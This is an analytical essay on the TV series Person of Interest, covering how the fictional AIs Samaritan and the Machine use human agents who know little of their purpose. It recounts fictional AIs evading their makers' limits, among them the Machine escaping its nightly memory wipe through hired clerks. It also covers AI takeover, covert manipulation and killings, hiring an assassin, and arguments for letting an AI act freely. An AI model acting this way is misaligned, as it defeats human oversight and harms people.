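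Greer seems to let something slip, and Control concludes that the target must be the Supreme Court, which is about to hear a case on surveillance. She sends Grice to clear the building and find the bomb. Greer then tells her that there is no bomb and that she has failed a test set by Samaritan. Greer's men kill Grice and take her away with a bag over her head.

The test is part of what Samaritan calls "The Correction", in which it removes people it considers obstacles, including the gang leaders Dominic and Elias. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan's side also eliminates the other ISA operatives who aren't loyal to it.

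To pass Samaritan's test, Control would have had to do nothing about what looked like a plan to blow up the Supreme Court. Her suspicion was reasonable, since Greer had arranged a real bombing at a courthouse a year earlier. Even the most conscientious agent would fail, because Northern Lights exists to stop such attacks. The test shows whether Control obeys Samaritan for its own sake or only because she thinks it protects the country.

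Samaritan doesn't have to convert or threaten operatives who obey under a false belief, but they may stop obeying once they learn the truth. According to TV Tropes, Greer also offers Control a place in Samaritan's new world, the only time anyone asks her to serve Samaritan knowingly, and she tells him to go to hell. By then, refusing can't save Grice or herself. She never appears in the series again, reportedly because the actress, Camryn Manheim, wasn't available for what the writers had planned.

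### Maple

Control's country faces a real threat from terrorists, but in Maple, the town Samaritan runs in "M.I.A." (broadcast on February 3, 2015), almost nothing except the jobs is clearly real. Reese and Root go to Maple because a truck that may have carried Shaw went there. They find the truck in a backyard with a stretcher and bloodstained medical equipment inside.

Much of Maple's economy was failing when a company called Carrow bought it up. Business recovered, but residents learned that people who complained about Carrow or asked too many questions lost their jobs or worse. TV Tropes' *M.I.A* suggests that Samaritan has been arranging "accidents" for inconvenient residents, which the episode implies but does not show.

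This control works through economic dependence, so Carrow doesn't need to persuade anyone or post guards. A worker who has watched the town nearly collapse risks losing a salary by speaking up, and probably can't find another employer nearby. The neighbors have the same reason to keep quiet, so nobody can tell how many others are suspicious.

The town's doctor knows more than most. A stranger phoned him one night for advice on a craniotomy, an operation that opens the skull. He gave the advice and did not call the police. Somebody has framed him for malpractice, so he must wear an ankle monitor. He doesn't know who the patient was or that an AI runs the town, but he understands that a secret operation took place and that reporting it would be dangerous.

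The mayor, Leslie Thompson, receives her instructions by e-mail. She tells Reese and Root that she was living in Pittsburgh when she had a heart attack. She woke up in Maple with a pacemaker and a new identity, and records listed her as dead under her old name. The senders told her she had a second chance at life, and she has since changed the town and its factory as they direct.

Thompson says she obeys under threat of death. TV Tropes interprets the gift of a new life as the threat, since whoever gave it to her can take it back. The pacemaker adds to the danger because Samaritan can kill someone through one, though nothing in this episode shows that Thompson knows this.

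Root drills through Thompson's hand to make her talk, and Thompson wrongly says that witnesses saw Shaw alive in the factory. The woman Reese and Root find there is Delia Jones, a Stock Exchange secretary whom Samaritan has kept alive after the gun battle to test a brain implant. A surgeon has been fitting these implants in a hidden part of the factory. The factory's open business, making tracking chips that Carrow sells legally, is also sinister.

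Finch concludes that Maple is an "ant farm". Samaritan makes the inhabitants content, then changes their circumstances and studies what they do. The workers are therefore its experimental subjects as well as its labor force. TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Season 4 Episode 13* recaps both the study of the town and the surgery in the factory. Residents can take part in the study unknowingly, just by living there, but anyone who puts an implant in a prisoner's brain knows they are doing it.

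### How Samaritan keeps them ignorant

Said's case is the fullest example of the method. Samaritan has programmers write code without knowing its purpose, and when they finish, it has them killed by people who don't know what the programmers did. Said can't tell Control what his code is for, and she can't read it on his laptop. Each has information that would have made the other suspicious, but they don't meet until she is holding him at gunpoint.

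The operatives' familiar employers matter as much as the information they lack. Grice takes his orders from the ISA and Thompson runs a town hall. Said believed he was working for a private company, which io9 calls a stealth startup, a young firm that keeps its product secret. That is an excellent cover because programmers at such a firm expect to be told little.

| Person | Apparent employer | What the person doesn't know | Likely cost of refusing |
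|---|---|---|---|
| Yasin Said | A private company | Who the client is, what the code does | Unclear, since he never tries |
| Devon Grice | The ISA | That his targets in Detroit are innocent | Death, under the program's own rules |
| Control | The US government | What is on the laptop, what Samaritan wants | Loss of all its warnings about attacks |
| The doctor | None; a stranger telephones | Who the patient is | His livelihood, perhaps his life |
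| Leslie Thompson | The town of Maple | What the changes in the town are for | Her life, she believes |

To keep its purpose secret from the agents and the town, Samaritan needs other people who know more, such as Travers to guard the laptop and Shelly to run the moles. It also has to stop anyone from putting two pieces of information together. When Grice opens the laptop, Samaritan has to destroy it, and Control concludes from the fire that there was something worth destroying.

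Travers handles his part badly by flatly refusing Control access. Planje criticizes the writing here, remarking that Travers might as well have been twirling a mustache and should have given her an excuse. The criticism also applies to the scheme. Control had been content for months to act without knowing very much, and a dull technical reason might have kept her content. She could tell from the flat refusal that somebody had something to hide.

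The Machine also uses people who don't know the purpose of their work, such as the typists who restored its memory. So secrecy can't be all that is wrong with Samaritan's method. It also matters what these people do and what happens to them afterwards.

### How far each of them is to blame

Planje's comparison between Control and Said is unfair to Said. Writing software is harmless on its face, and people do it every day for clients whose plans they don't know. But only the reason for a killing could justify it, so someone who kills without learning the reason has ignored what she most needed to know. Said might have been more curious, but he had no sign that the code would hurt anybody, and the series never explains what it was for.

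The same distinction separates the people in Maple. An assembly worker who makes a legal tracking chip has done little wrong, even if he suspects Carrow is an odd company. The doctor's advice may have helped keep a patient alive. His silence is harder to excuse, but Samaritan had already punished him with the device on his ankle. The surgeon in the factory can't plead ignorance, whoever he thought he was working for, because he could see what he was doing to Delia.

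Control has a better excuse than the surgeon, since she believed she was saving lives and sometimes was. Decima lied to her, spied on her and cut off her information when she asked a reasonable question. But she was also in charge. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread on "A House Divided", she helped argue for Samaritan by telling the president's adviser that her program had stopped an attack near his children's school. She had also spent years in a program that killed its own people for knowing too much or wanting to leave, which helps explain why so few of them warned her about anything.

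Grice is sometimes more merciful than his orders call for. He lets Shaw go in one episode, and in "Control-Alt-Delete" he breaks off a fight with Reese when he realizes that they both know her. But he makes these exceptions for a friend and someone who knows her. He shows no such mercy to the three men in Detroit, whom he has no reason to like, even though he has no evidence of his own against them.

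Planje contrasts Shaw with Control, presenting Shaw as someone who asked the right questions and changed sides. Shaw eventually did both, but Cole asked first, and she kept working until the program tried to kill her. She had also killed the engineer. Her history suggests that to refuse, the agents needed courage and somebody outside the program who could tell them the truth and protect them afterwards. Almost none of them had such a person.

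Reese tells Thompson that she should not follow orders blindly, even when she has no choice, and that she will deserve whatever Samaritan does to her. This is harsh coming from a man who once followed the CIA's orders himself and whose partner has just tortured her. But he has a point, because Thompson had authority over the town and her neighbors had to live with the changes she made.

She then refuses, knowing the danger. When Reese and Root leave, she stays behind to quit her job, and according to TV Tropes she is unlikely to live long afterwards. Samaritan soon abandons Maple. Without Carrow the town will almost certainly collapse, so the residents who kept quiet to save their jobs will lose them anyway.

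## Root, the Machine's devotee

Root knows she works for the Machine, unlike Leslie Thompson, the mayor who obeyed anonymous e-mails. She kidnapped the Machine's maker and killed two people while trying to reach it. Nobody pays or threatens her. She serves the Machine because she thinks it is better than people, whom she at first considers hardly worth saving.

### From hired killer to follower

Root's real name is Samantha Groves, and she grew up in Bishop, Texas. In 1991 she saw her friend Hanna Frey get into the car of a local man, Trent Russell. She told the librarian, but the librarian was in love with Russell and called her a liar. Hanna never came home. Two years later Samantha stole $100,000 from a drug lord's bank account and framed Russell for the theft, which got him killed. She then used the same skills as a hacker and contract killer. Her alias is the name of the account with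 complete control over a computer.

Root was using unwitting helpers well before Samaritan did. In "Root Cause", her first episode, she needs someone to take the blame for a congressman's murder. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread, the patsy is Scott Powell, who has lost his job and hidden it from his family. A temp agency calls him in to work at the congressman's event, and Root plants evidence on his laptop.

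At the end of the first season, Root kidnaps Finch to find out where the Machine is. Abigail Nussbaum quotes their argument in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*. Root says people do selfish things because nobody designed them and they are "just bad code", while the Machine is perfect by design. Finch says he built only a system. Root replies that anything that understands human behavior must be at least as intelligent as a human, and that he took such a being, removed its voice and handed it to corrupt officials. Her inference is shaky, since a system might predict people without having a mind, but the series supports her view.

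Root gets her chance in the second-season finale, "God Mode". Decima's virus makes the Machine restart, and it calls to offer whoever answers full access for 24 hours. Finch splits the call so that both Root and Reese receive it. But when they reach the site that housed the Machine, it is gone, and Root is devastated. A commenter on Woodbury's *Welcome to the Machine* (2015), a blog post about the show's theology, noticed that Root had talked of setting the Machine free but mostly wanted to see it.

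Finch puts Root in a psychiatric hospital, where the Machine contacts her. She tells her doctor that the Machine is really keeping her there because they disagree about "methodology". PopMatters takes the disagreement to be between her contempt for people and the Machine's compassion for them. We have only Root's word for this arrangement, but she leaves the hospital working for the Machine on its terms.

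### What an analog interface does

The Machine calls Root its "Analog Interface", according to her profile on the Person of Interest Wiki. The name describes her as a kind of connector, through which a machine that deals in data can use a person's hands, face and voice. The Machine tells her where to go and what she will find there, and it can speak to other people through her.

The Machine's first directions to Root are very short. In "God Mode", according to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread on the episode, it says "3 o'clock", meaning to her right. Root says she understands, grabs Finch and leaves. Such short directions work only with someone who will act at once without asking why.

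In the third-season episode "Aletheia", Hersh captures Root and crushes her phone. Control alternately injects her with tranquilizers and amphetamines, a treatment that will eventually stop her heart, until Root admits that she is the interface. To cut the connection, Control removes a bone from Root's right ear without anesthetic. But Control has left her own phone on a table, and the Machine is using it to send Root Morse code at a pitch that younger people can hear and older people usually can't.

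MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread on "Aletheia" gives the decoded text of the Machine's message to Root. It begins with "sorry", then tells her who is frightened, citing sweating, a raised heart rate and fast breathing. It also gives two clock positions to show her where to turn, and identifies whose knee is weak from a torn ligament that surgery only partly repaired. The message contains no orders, and the Machine leaves the fighting to Root. She steals Control's knife and puts Control in the chair.

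Root then asks the Machine what to do with her prisoner and speaks its answer aloud. When Control claims that the Machine belongs to her, it replies that Control belongs to it. It forbids her to question its judgment or pursue its agents, and says it wants to save her. Control asks from what, but Root only laughs. Gizmodo's *The Machine speaks on Person of Interest* questions how much of this came from the Machine and how much was Root's interpretation. Nobody else in the room can check, and even the pronoun "she" may be Root's invention.

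The operation leaves Root deaf in that ear, and she later has a cochlear implant, a device that turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. The Machine can speak to her through it without being overheard, nobody can crush it underfoot, and it leaves her hands free. But the Machine still has to see where she is. TV Tropes notes that in "Allegiance", Greer's people switch off the cameras in a subway station while Root is hunting him there, then raise the feedback on the loudspeakers. The implant also endangers her. When the rebuilt Machine mistakes her for a threat in "SNAFU", she takes an anesthetic so that it can't use the implant against her.

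The Machine usually tells Root what to do but not why. She obtains a bulletproof briefcase long before anyone knows it will have to hold the Machine. In "QSO" she works out why she has been sent to a radio station only after she gets there. In "If-Then-Else" the Machine simulates many escapes and passes on only the last plan, which has roughly a 2% chance of success.

Root may know as little about an errand's purpose as Thompson did. But she knows who wants it done, which Thompson did not, and she has seen how earlier errands turned out.

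### Three recruits and seven servers

Root also recruits three hackers for the Machine, all of them former numbers. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, she enters the facility where Jason Greenfield is a prisoner, saves him from an ambush by Vigilance and gives him money and travel documents. He goes to Colombia, and she later sends Daniel Casey there to find him, on the orders of "a mutual friend". The third recruit is Daizo. Root and the three men steal computer equipment from companies around New York, and in "A House Divided" the men are waiting for her in a van.

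They need the equipment to tamper with seven servers that are due to become part of Samaritan. In "Deus Ex Machina", Root and Shaw enter Samaritan's data center using chips they cut from the guards' arms. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread on the finale quotes Root's explanation that the servers force Samaritan to ignore seven invented identities. Its cameras can still film Finch, but it identifies him as the invented man and ignores him.

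The protection requires everyone to live as the invented person, with that person's job and habits, because odd behavior would attract attention. It doesn't work against Martine Rousseau, who recognizes Shaw across a department store.

The plan did not destroy Samaritan. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* review welcomed this, since bringing down the system by wiring something into a few servers would have felt like cheating.

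Three of the seven identities go to Greenfield, Casey and Daizo. A viewer on the MetaFilter thread counted fewer than seven main characters, wondered who the others were, and suggested that the writers might be quietly showing that Root looks after her people. The hackers never return, so we learn little about what they knew or why they agreed, though Greenfield plainly owed her a favor. They fare better than Yasin Said and his friends, since they finish their work and get new lives.

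### When the Machine stops talking

Root keeps serving the Machine when it mostly stops talking to her, so its instructions aren't her only reason for serving it. In "Prophets", broadcast on October 21, 2014, she tells Finch that the Machine hasn't talked to her since Samaritan came online, and that she is afraid. The Machine still gets her to the state Board of Elections, but she works out for herself that Samaritan has rigged the election for governor and plans to kill Simon Lee, a pollster who won't accept the result.

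When Rousseau finds Lee's hotel, Root starts a gunfight to draw her away, and both women are wounded. Lee is a stranger, no more important to Root than Scott Powell was when she framed him. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 5* records Root telling Finch that even if they win the war, there is "no chance in hell" that they will all survive. Root does all this without guidance, so her service in this episode must rest on belief.

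Root's devotion to the Machine is tested in "M.I.A.", after Samaritan captures Shaw, whom Root loves. The Machine sends a coded message telling the team to stop looking for Shaw. Root hates the instruction. She says goodbye and leaves. A couple of months later she returns to work, but in "Asylum" she goes into a Samaritan base to find Shaw, knowing it is a trap.

Root believes in the Machine but doesn't always obey it, and the Machine doesn't punish her when she disobeys. When Samaritan captures her and Finch, the Machine reveals its own location in exchange for their release.

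### The dispute with Finch

Root and Finch argue for years about how freely the Machine should act. In "Root Path", a third-season episode, she asks how badly he had to break it to make it care about people. He answers that caring about people made it work, and offers to teach her to care too. She accepts more of this than she admits. By the fourth season she tells Finch that he is the difference between the Machine and Samaritan.

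Root thinks that if Finch taught the Machine well, he should trust it, a conclusion he can't accept. In the fifth season, she begs him to let it take the initiative, because Samaritan has none of its scruples and is winning. Her best evidence is an experiment in which she and Finch seal small copies of the two AIs in a laptop and let them fight. Samaritan's copy wins tens of billions of times without a loss, so restraining the Machine may leave Samaritan in control of the world.

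Finch's best argument comes from the third season, when the Machine wanted the team to kill Roger McCourt, Decima's ally in Congress, and they refused. Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night's Person Of Interest* recounts how Finch later reminds Shaw of this and warns that killing one man to protect many could lead to killing a great many people for the majority. The Machine was right about the danger, since people died after Samaritan came online. That makes Finch's worry more serious, because an AI with a good record is harder to refuse the next time.

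Finch wants people to limit the Machine from outside, whereas Root trusts the limits it has already learned. In "QSO" they nearly swap positions. A radio host is in danger for noticing Samaritan's coded signals, and Finch is uneasy that the Machine won't force him to quit. Root, who doesn't want an AI that can do whatever it likes with people, defends the Machine for leaving him free to choose.

Later events partly support Finch. The rebuilt Machine, which he has opened up, loses its sense of time in "SNAFU" and sends an amateur assassin after Reese. It also makes a complaint that Samaritan could have made. According to TV Tropes' *Season 5, Episode 11*, it says in a later episode that it can stop a few murders but not the self-destructive behavior that leads to them.

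### The meeting in "The Cold War"

Samaritan has its own interface, a boy called Gabriel Hayward. The fan wiki compares his name with that of the angel Gabriel, God's messenger. In "Control-Alt-Delete" he walks up to the White House and demands to see the president. We never learn how he came to serve Samaritan, what he wants or what would happen if he refused. Root chose the Machine as an adult after years of searching for it, a choice a child can hardly make.

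The Machine and Samaritan meet in "The Cold War", broadcast on December 16, 2014, after Samaritan has spent two days getting the Machine's attention. On the first day, Samaritan removes almost all crime from New York. Reese goes to stop a woman from murdering her husband, but Lambert is already there, telling her that her husband has died of an "accidental" insulin overdose. The Machine still won't meet. Samaritan then releases people's secrets, including the names of protected witnesses, and Mark Watches counts seven deaths among the witnesses alone.

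TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* describes how the invitation is finally delivered in a church. Root points a gun at Lambert, Rousseau points one at Root, and Reese aims at Rousseau from the rafters. Nobody fires, and Root takes the address. The address is an elementary school, where she sits at a desk opposite Gabriel.

The table combines accounts of their conversation by TVLine, Gizmodo and the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*.

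| Subject | Samaritan, through Gabriel | The Machine, through Root |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | It is an excuse for ideology, which leads to killing. People need structure or they will destroy themselves. | The world belongs to people, and they must be free to choose. |
| Why not wipe people out | Both AIs live on the information people generate, and would have no purpose without them. | Protecting people is what it is for. |
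| Gods | "I am a god", and the only thing people will need to believe in. | There is little difference between gods and monsters. |
| Morality | The Machine's moral code has wavered, and Finch could not stop it from evolving. | Samaritan has no moral code and does not deserve to be in the world. |
| The outcome | The Machine can't win. | It agrees. |

Samaritan's case for ruling has some merit, since people have fought religious and political wars for thousands of years and fewer New Yorkers are victims of crime on its first day. The A.V. Club's *Person of Interest* review treats the two days, one perfect and one bad, as a demonstration of why Samaritan deserves to rule, but the demonstration is rigged. Mark Watches objects that the perfect day required thousands of interventions, including executions without trial, so it can't justify them. The bad day is also poor evidence that people destroy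 themselves, because Samaritan gave them the means and the motive.

The Machine's case also has a weakness. It defends free will, but its agents have followed orders they didn't understand, and it ordered them to kill McCourt. Its best answer is that they were free to refuse that order and did refuse it.

Samaritan asks whether the Machine will die to save its human agents. The Machine replies that they share its beliefs, which comes close to offering their lives. Four months later, in "Asylum", it accepts much the same bargain when it gives up its location to save Root and Finch. Perhaps it changed its mind, or perhaps it had always been willing to die for its agents but not to surrender the world to Samaritan.

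The two AIs could presumably have had this argument directly in a fraction of a second, but the writers needed people the audience could watch. There is also a plausible reason within the story, since any network link might have revealed the Machine's location to Samaritan. Speaking through Root keeps that location secret but puts her in danger. Shaw is so worried Root is walking into a trap that she leaves the team's hideout to help her.

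The human speakers also affect what the words mean. When the Machine claims that its agents would die for their beliefs, it speaks through Root, who is one of those agents and could stop talking or walk out. When Gabriel announces that people will believe only in Samaritan, we can't tell whether he believes it himself. Gizmodo's critic disliked the familiar device of a godlike being speaking through a small child, but it suits Samaritan, which wants someone to relay its words without adding an opinion.

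### Her death and her voice

Root dies in "The Day the World Went Away", broadcast on May 31, 2016. After Samaritan discovers Finch's false identity, Root is driving him away from its operatives when one of them, Jeff Blackwell, shoots her. Shortly before this, in a conversation PopMatters quotes, she tells Finch why she isn't afraid of death. She argues that the Machine has to model people to predict them, and that it now knows the people it watches the most better than they know themselves. She says that Nathan Ingram and Joss Carter are therefore still inside it, and "as long as the Machine lives, we never die".

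The police arrest Finch. A phone rings at the station, and the Machine talks to him in Root's voice, the first voice it has chosen. It frees the other prisoners so that he can escape. TV Tropes points out that the episode also begins with Finch talking to the Machine, which can't yet answer him.

While Root is alive, the Machine speaks to other people through her, and she can laugh at a question instead of answering it. After her death, it uses her voice and she can no longer refuse. She never agrees to this on screen, though she would probably have been delighted. Finch finds it disturbing, and the Machine tries a different voice for him. In the finale, it also appears to him in her form and gives Shaw a last message from her.

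Root may not have survived in any sense, because a model can accurately predict what she would have said without being a person. The Machine doesn't seem to think a model is enough. It ran thousands of simulations to find a way to prevent her death, and it tells Finch that it has grieved for the people it lost.

### Root as a believer

Root calls the Machine a god, and some critics have taken her seriously. Doux Reviews' critic had thought her delusional, but in reviewing "Root Path" asked whether believing in God isn't simply believing in a benevolent force that knows everything. The Machine fits that description fairly well. PopMatters argues that nearly everyone who deals directly with either AI, apart from Finch, sees it as something like a god. Greer wants a god who will impose order, while the Machine accepts that human life is messy.

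Woodbury compares the war with the War in Heaven in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, seeing both as conflicts between forcing people into heaven and leaving them free to choose it. He calls Samaritan an enlightened despot and the Machine the "still small voice", the biblical phrase for the way God speaks to Elijah. Root hears the Machine through an implant, so the phrase is almost literal for her.

Sandra Miesel's *Who watches the watchers?* in Catholic World Report is more skeptical. She observes that the characters never pray, even when about to die, and that some treat the AIs as deities because they know no other God. She compares Samaritan and Greer to the Beast and his false prophet in the Book of Revelation. In her view, the Machine ends as "a sort of electronic angel".

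These readings explain why Root obeys the Machine without being paid or given reasons, why she is afraid when it goes silent, and why she is calm about dying. They also draw a parallel between her and Greer, Samaritan's devotee.

Root's relationship with Finch is harder to fit into a religious reading of her character. Believers can't usually argue with their god's maker, but Root spends years telling Finch that he built the Machine badly, and he sometimes wins the argument. She also has to help carry the Machine out of danger in a briefcase and repair it when it malfunctions. In "The Cold War," she has to voice the Machine's low opinion of gods.

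Root undergoes what religion calls a conversion. Miesel argues that the characters find redemption through their relationships with one another, but one of the relationships that changes Root most is with the Machine, which Miesel says is manifestly not a deity. The Machine picks Root when she is a murderer who despises people, argues with her and gives her people to save. Finch and Shaw also help change her. In "Root Path" she assures Finch that she is "one of the good guys now", and in "Prophets" she takes a bullet for a pollster.

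Root uses the word "god" for Samaritan as well as the Machine. In "The Cold War" she tells Lambert, "Samaritan may be a god, but you're just flesh and blood." For her the word seems to mean only that an AI is immensely powerful. She could have served Samaritan on those grounds, but she fights it until her death.

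## The Machine's other helpers, informed and uninformed

In "The Cold War", the Machine speaks through Root to tell Samaritan that people must be free to choose. Root can say this honestly because she knows what she serves and sometimes disobeys it. Most of the Machine's other helpers know less than she does, and some have never heard of it.

### Thornhill's clerks

In "Zero Day", broadcast on May 2, 2013, the Machine breaks a ten-day silence to give Finch the number of Ernest Thornhill, who owns a data-entry company in New York. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread on the episode, Thornhill appeared from nowhere six months earlier, opened a bank account with one penny and turned it into $20 million. His secretary says he is away on business, and the employees Carter questions have never met him. The only photograph of him is a composite of three others. His last e-mail came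 from a public park, where the security cameras show nobody. Finch recognizes his own algorithm and realizes that the Machine has invented Thornhill.

Finch has meanwhile gone into the company posing as an IT worker. He finds the clerks typing out pages of gibberish from old dot-matrix printers. The gibberish is the Machine's memory, which Finch's code deletes every night. The clerks restore it in a daily cycle:

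1. Before midnight, the Machine encrypts its memories and prints them on paper.
2. At midnight, the deletion runs, and the Machine restarts without them.
3. The next day, the clerks type the printed pages into the company's computers.
4. The Machine gets its old memories back, adds the new day's to them and prints everything again.

The method works because Finch's code can delete what the Machine stores but not what is on paper. The Machine also doesn't have to remember the plan. After a restart, it presumably doesn't know that it owns a data-entry company, but the clerks still come in the next morning because it is their job. The episode calls the arrangement "an external hard drive made up of people and paper". It isn't a very good one, and Root says that losing and reloading so much every day has nearly crippled the Machine.

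The clerks know only their employer's false name and the text they type, which they can't read. Yasin Said, who wrote code for Samaritan without knowing its purpose, was in a similar position. The clerks are better off because nobody kills them when the work is done and, as far as we know, they can resign. But they are helping a surveillance system escape a limit its maker set, and some of them might have objected had they known.

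The job is also more dangerous than it looks, because Decima believes Thornhill is real and wants him dead. Decima's men get into a gunfight with Reese and Shaw at the company. The clerks seem to have gone home by then, since Root has to break in.

A driver is less lucky and ends up in hospital when Decima blows up a rented car with a drone. The Machine had rented it in Thornhill's name to collect him from the airport, although Thornhill didn't exist. Finch had received a number for Thornhill but none for the driver. Decima's virus had disrupted the numbers by then, so perhaps the Machine couldn't have given a warning, but it had put the driver at risk by ordering the car.

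Viewers on the MetaFilter thread feel sorry for the Machine, and one thinks Finch treated it with unspeakable cruelty. None of them asks what happened to the clerks. The series never explains this, though the Machine no longer needs them once the restart at the end of the episode frees it.

### The amateur killer

The Machine uses a person for a much worse purpose in "SNAFU", the second episode of the last season. Finch has just rebuilt it, and it produces 30 numbers at once, most of them worthless. One belongs to a student who made a bomb threat to get out of school, and another to an actor who plays a murderer on stage.

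Finch and Root decide that the Machine lacks context and have it review their histories. It sees a long record of violence, concludes that the team is a threat and locks the two of them in a subway car. It has also hired Laurie Granger, one of the 30 numbers, to kill Reese.

Finch works out that the Machine can't tell the past from the present and is reliving the 42 times he destroyed an earlier version of it. He shows it the people the team has saved, in order, until it sees how he and his friends have changed. The Machine apologizes, but it can't call Granger off because it has paid her in advance, so Reese has to overpower her.

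The damage explains why the Machine chose the wrong target, but not why it was able to hire a killer. It evidently knew how to find someone willing, pay her and stay hidden. In the finale, when it knows who its friends are, it hires snipers through a front company in much the same way.

Granger is less deceived than the clerks, because she knows that the job is murder, though she may not know who is paying. The Machine's worse fault is leaving itself no way to cancel the order, whereas Reese can usually stop before he shoots when Finch's team has misjudged someone.

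Harper Rose, a former number, falls between these two cases. The Machine used her anonymously before recruiting her openly, so at first she didn't know who her client was. She could turn down a job, but nobody had told her about the war between the two AIs, so she couldn't decide whether to take a side in it.

### How Finch hires Reese

Unlike Harper, Reese gets an offer before he does any work. In the transcript of the first episode on the Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot* page, Finch makes the offer hard to refuse.

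Finch's lawyer gets Reese out of a police station, and two security men drive him to meet Finch at the Queensboro Bridge. Finch knows that Reese has spent months trying to drink himself to death and is considering quicker methods. He tells Reese that he needs a purpose and, "more specifically", a job. He points out a woman named Diane Hansen, says that she will be involved in something terrible that week, and asks Reese to prevent it. Reese takes Finch for a bored rich man with a grudge against an ex-wife. When one of the guards blocks his way, Reese hits him in the face and leaves.

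Reese goes to sleep in a cheap hotel and wakes up in an expensive one with his left hand tied to the bed. He hears someone beating a woman in the next room. He breaks a mirror, cuts himself loose with the glass and bursts in to find Finch sitting with a newspaper. The screams come from a three-year-old wiretap recording of a man murdering his wife for the insurance money. Finch tells Reese that he was too late for her and too late for Jessica, the woman Reese loved, who was killed while he was on the other side of the world. Finch asks him again, and Reese agrees.

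This is a cruel way to recruit Reese, and Finch does it without the Machine. He promises never to lie to Reese as the government did, but when Reese asks where the numbers come from, Finch says it doesn't really matter. Reese says that at the CIA he at least "knew who was picking up the tab". Finch tells him about the Machine later in the episode, whereas the agents at Northern Lights serve for years without learning what "Research" is.

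Reese goes on refusing things for the rest of the series.

| Episode | What Reese refuses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Pilot" | Finch's job | Finch abducts him and asks again |
| "The Contingency" | To work on any more numbers unless the Machine helps him find Finch, whom Root has kidnapped | The Machine gives him a lead |
| "God Mode" | To stop for a stranger's number while Finch is missing | He objects, then does it |
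| "Aletheia" | To go on working for Finch at all | He leaves, and in "4C" the Machine changes his flight |
| "return 0" | To let Finch die in his place | The Machine helps him |

The second case is the best evidence for the Machine. When Reese threatens to quit, the Machine gives him the number of Hanna Frey, the girl whose disappearance leads him to Root. Reese could bargain only because he had the right to refuse. Control tries something similar with Samaritan when she asks to see a suspect's laptop, and Samaritan cuts off her information.

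In "God Mode" the Machine is firmer. According to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* thread, Reese agrees only reluctantly to help a stranger. These rescues delay him in the race to reach Finch, but nothing in the episode forces him to carry them out.

"Aletheia" shows that he can leave. TV Tropes' *Recap* notes that he comes back to New York only to tell Finch he is done with the team. Nobody threatens him or tries to kill him, as Northern Lights did with Shaw and Cole. But when he refuses, Finch and the Machine both tend to try another approach, and the changed flight is hard to reconcile with the Machine's speech about free choice. The Machine put a man who had resigned on a plane with an assassin because it knew he would help once he was there.

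### The radio host who stays

Max Greene's case in "QSO" looks like a purer test, because he gets the facts and then does the opposite of what everyone advises. Greene presents *Mysterious Transmissions*, a conspiracy show on the New York station that Samaritan uses to send coded orders. The Machine sends Root to work as his producer. A listener named Warren notices that the interference on the show contains messages and calls in to discuss it. He later calls again and threatens to kill himself. Reese rushes to Warren's apartment and finds that Warren has been dead for hours, although he still seems to be on the line with Greene.

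Root gets Greene away from the men sent to kill him, and Greene and Reese later rescue her from Samaritan's people. The team then offers to relocate him under a new identity, but he refuses. He has spent his career insisting that somebody is hiding something, and he has just learned that he was right. Reese and Root leave him after he promises to forget the whole day, but he almost immediately tells his audience everything. They don't believe him because he is a conspiracy theorist, but his secretary, acting for Samaritan, poisons his drink.

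Greene knew his life was in danger, because people had tried to kill him that day. The Machine could surely have stopped him from broadcasting, for instance by cutting off the transmitter or getting the station to fire him. It let him go back on the air, which fits the principle it stated in "The Cold War".

A less flattering explanation is that the Machine no longer needed Greene. It had sent Root to the station to reach Shaw using Samaritan's equipment, and she had done so before Greene made his choice. Finch is appalled that the plan took no account of Greene's life. "4C" suggests that the Machine is less scrupulous about leaving people free to choose when it still needs something from them.

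I'm still inclined to give the Machine some credit, because its people risked their lives to get Greene out and had somewhere safe to send him.

 

### The Washington team

The Machine needs a lot of help from Logan Pierce, Joey Durban and Harper Rose, who appear in "Synecdoche", broadcast on June 7, 2016. Reese, Shaw and Fusco go to Washington because the Machine has given them the president's number. A group opposed to government surveillance plans to kill him, and Samaritan does nothing, although it should treat the plot as a threat to national security. Shaw stops the attack by shooting at the president, which keeps him on the ground while a drone rams his car.

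While Reese's team is protecting the president, Pierce gets Reese into a fundraiser, Harper helps Fusco escape from the Secret Service, and Durban gets the team out of a plaza by posing as a military official. The three then explain that they are a second team working on the Machine's numbers, and that they were protecting Reese because his cover identity had come up as an irrelevant number.

These three know what they work for, and each was once a number that Reese dealt with. In the second season, while Reese was guarding him, Pierce gave Reese a $2 million watch with a tracker inside to learn who his rescuers were. He must have found out three years later, when the Machine made him its offer.

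We never see the Machine make these offers, so we don't know how it worded them or whether anyone turned it down. An episode about the people who accepted would be unlikely to show any who refused. The three also owe the Machine their lives, which may make it awkward to refuse. Still, gratitude is a much weaker form of pressure than Decima's insurance policy or the Maple mayor's pacemaker.

Not everyone whose number the Machine gives goes on to help it. One of the 30 people in "SNAFU" is Jeff Blackwell, an ex-convict looking for work, whom the team checks and dismisses as harmless. At the end of the episode, a recruiter called Mona hires him for Samaritan. Root later tries to tell him what his employer is, but he stays and eventually kills her. Samaritan had given him a job, while Finch's team, which had saved Pierce's life, had done nothing for him.

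### Fusco, whom his friends keep in the dark

Lionel Fusco is the hardest case because his friends are hiding the truth from him. He is a corrupt detective when Reese forces him to help in the first episode, and he becomes honest over the next few years. During that time he works on the Machine's numbers, but nobody tells him where they come from.

By the fifth season this ignorance has become dangerous. The FBI and Internal Affairs suspect Fusco of shooting two gang leaders whom Samaritan had attacked. He starts investigating a series of disappearances, and Samaritan labels him a "potential obstructionist". In "A More Perfect Union" he follows the case to a demolition site, where he finds the bodies of several missing people and is still inside when the demolition begins.

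Root visits Fusco in the hospital in "QSO". She regrets letting him investigate, and brings identity papers, made by the Machine, so that he and his son can disappear. Finch comes too, and repeats that Fusco is safer not knowing. Fusco points out that not knowing isn't keeping him safe, and quits.

Finch's argument is reasonable, since Samaritan kills people who discover it and a man who knows nothing can't give himself away. But it suits someone who can be trusted not to investigate, and Fusco is a homicide detective. He comes across Samaritan's victims anyway, and his ignorance prevents him from recognizing what he has found and how careful he needs to be. Quitting doesn't protect him either, because in the next episode he nearly dies in a flu outbreak that Samaritan has started.

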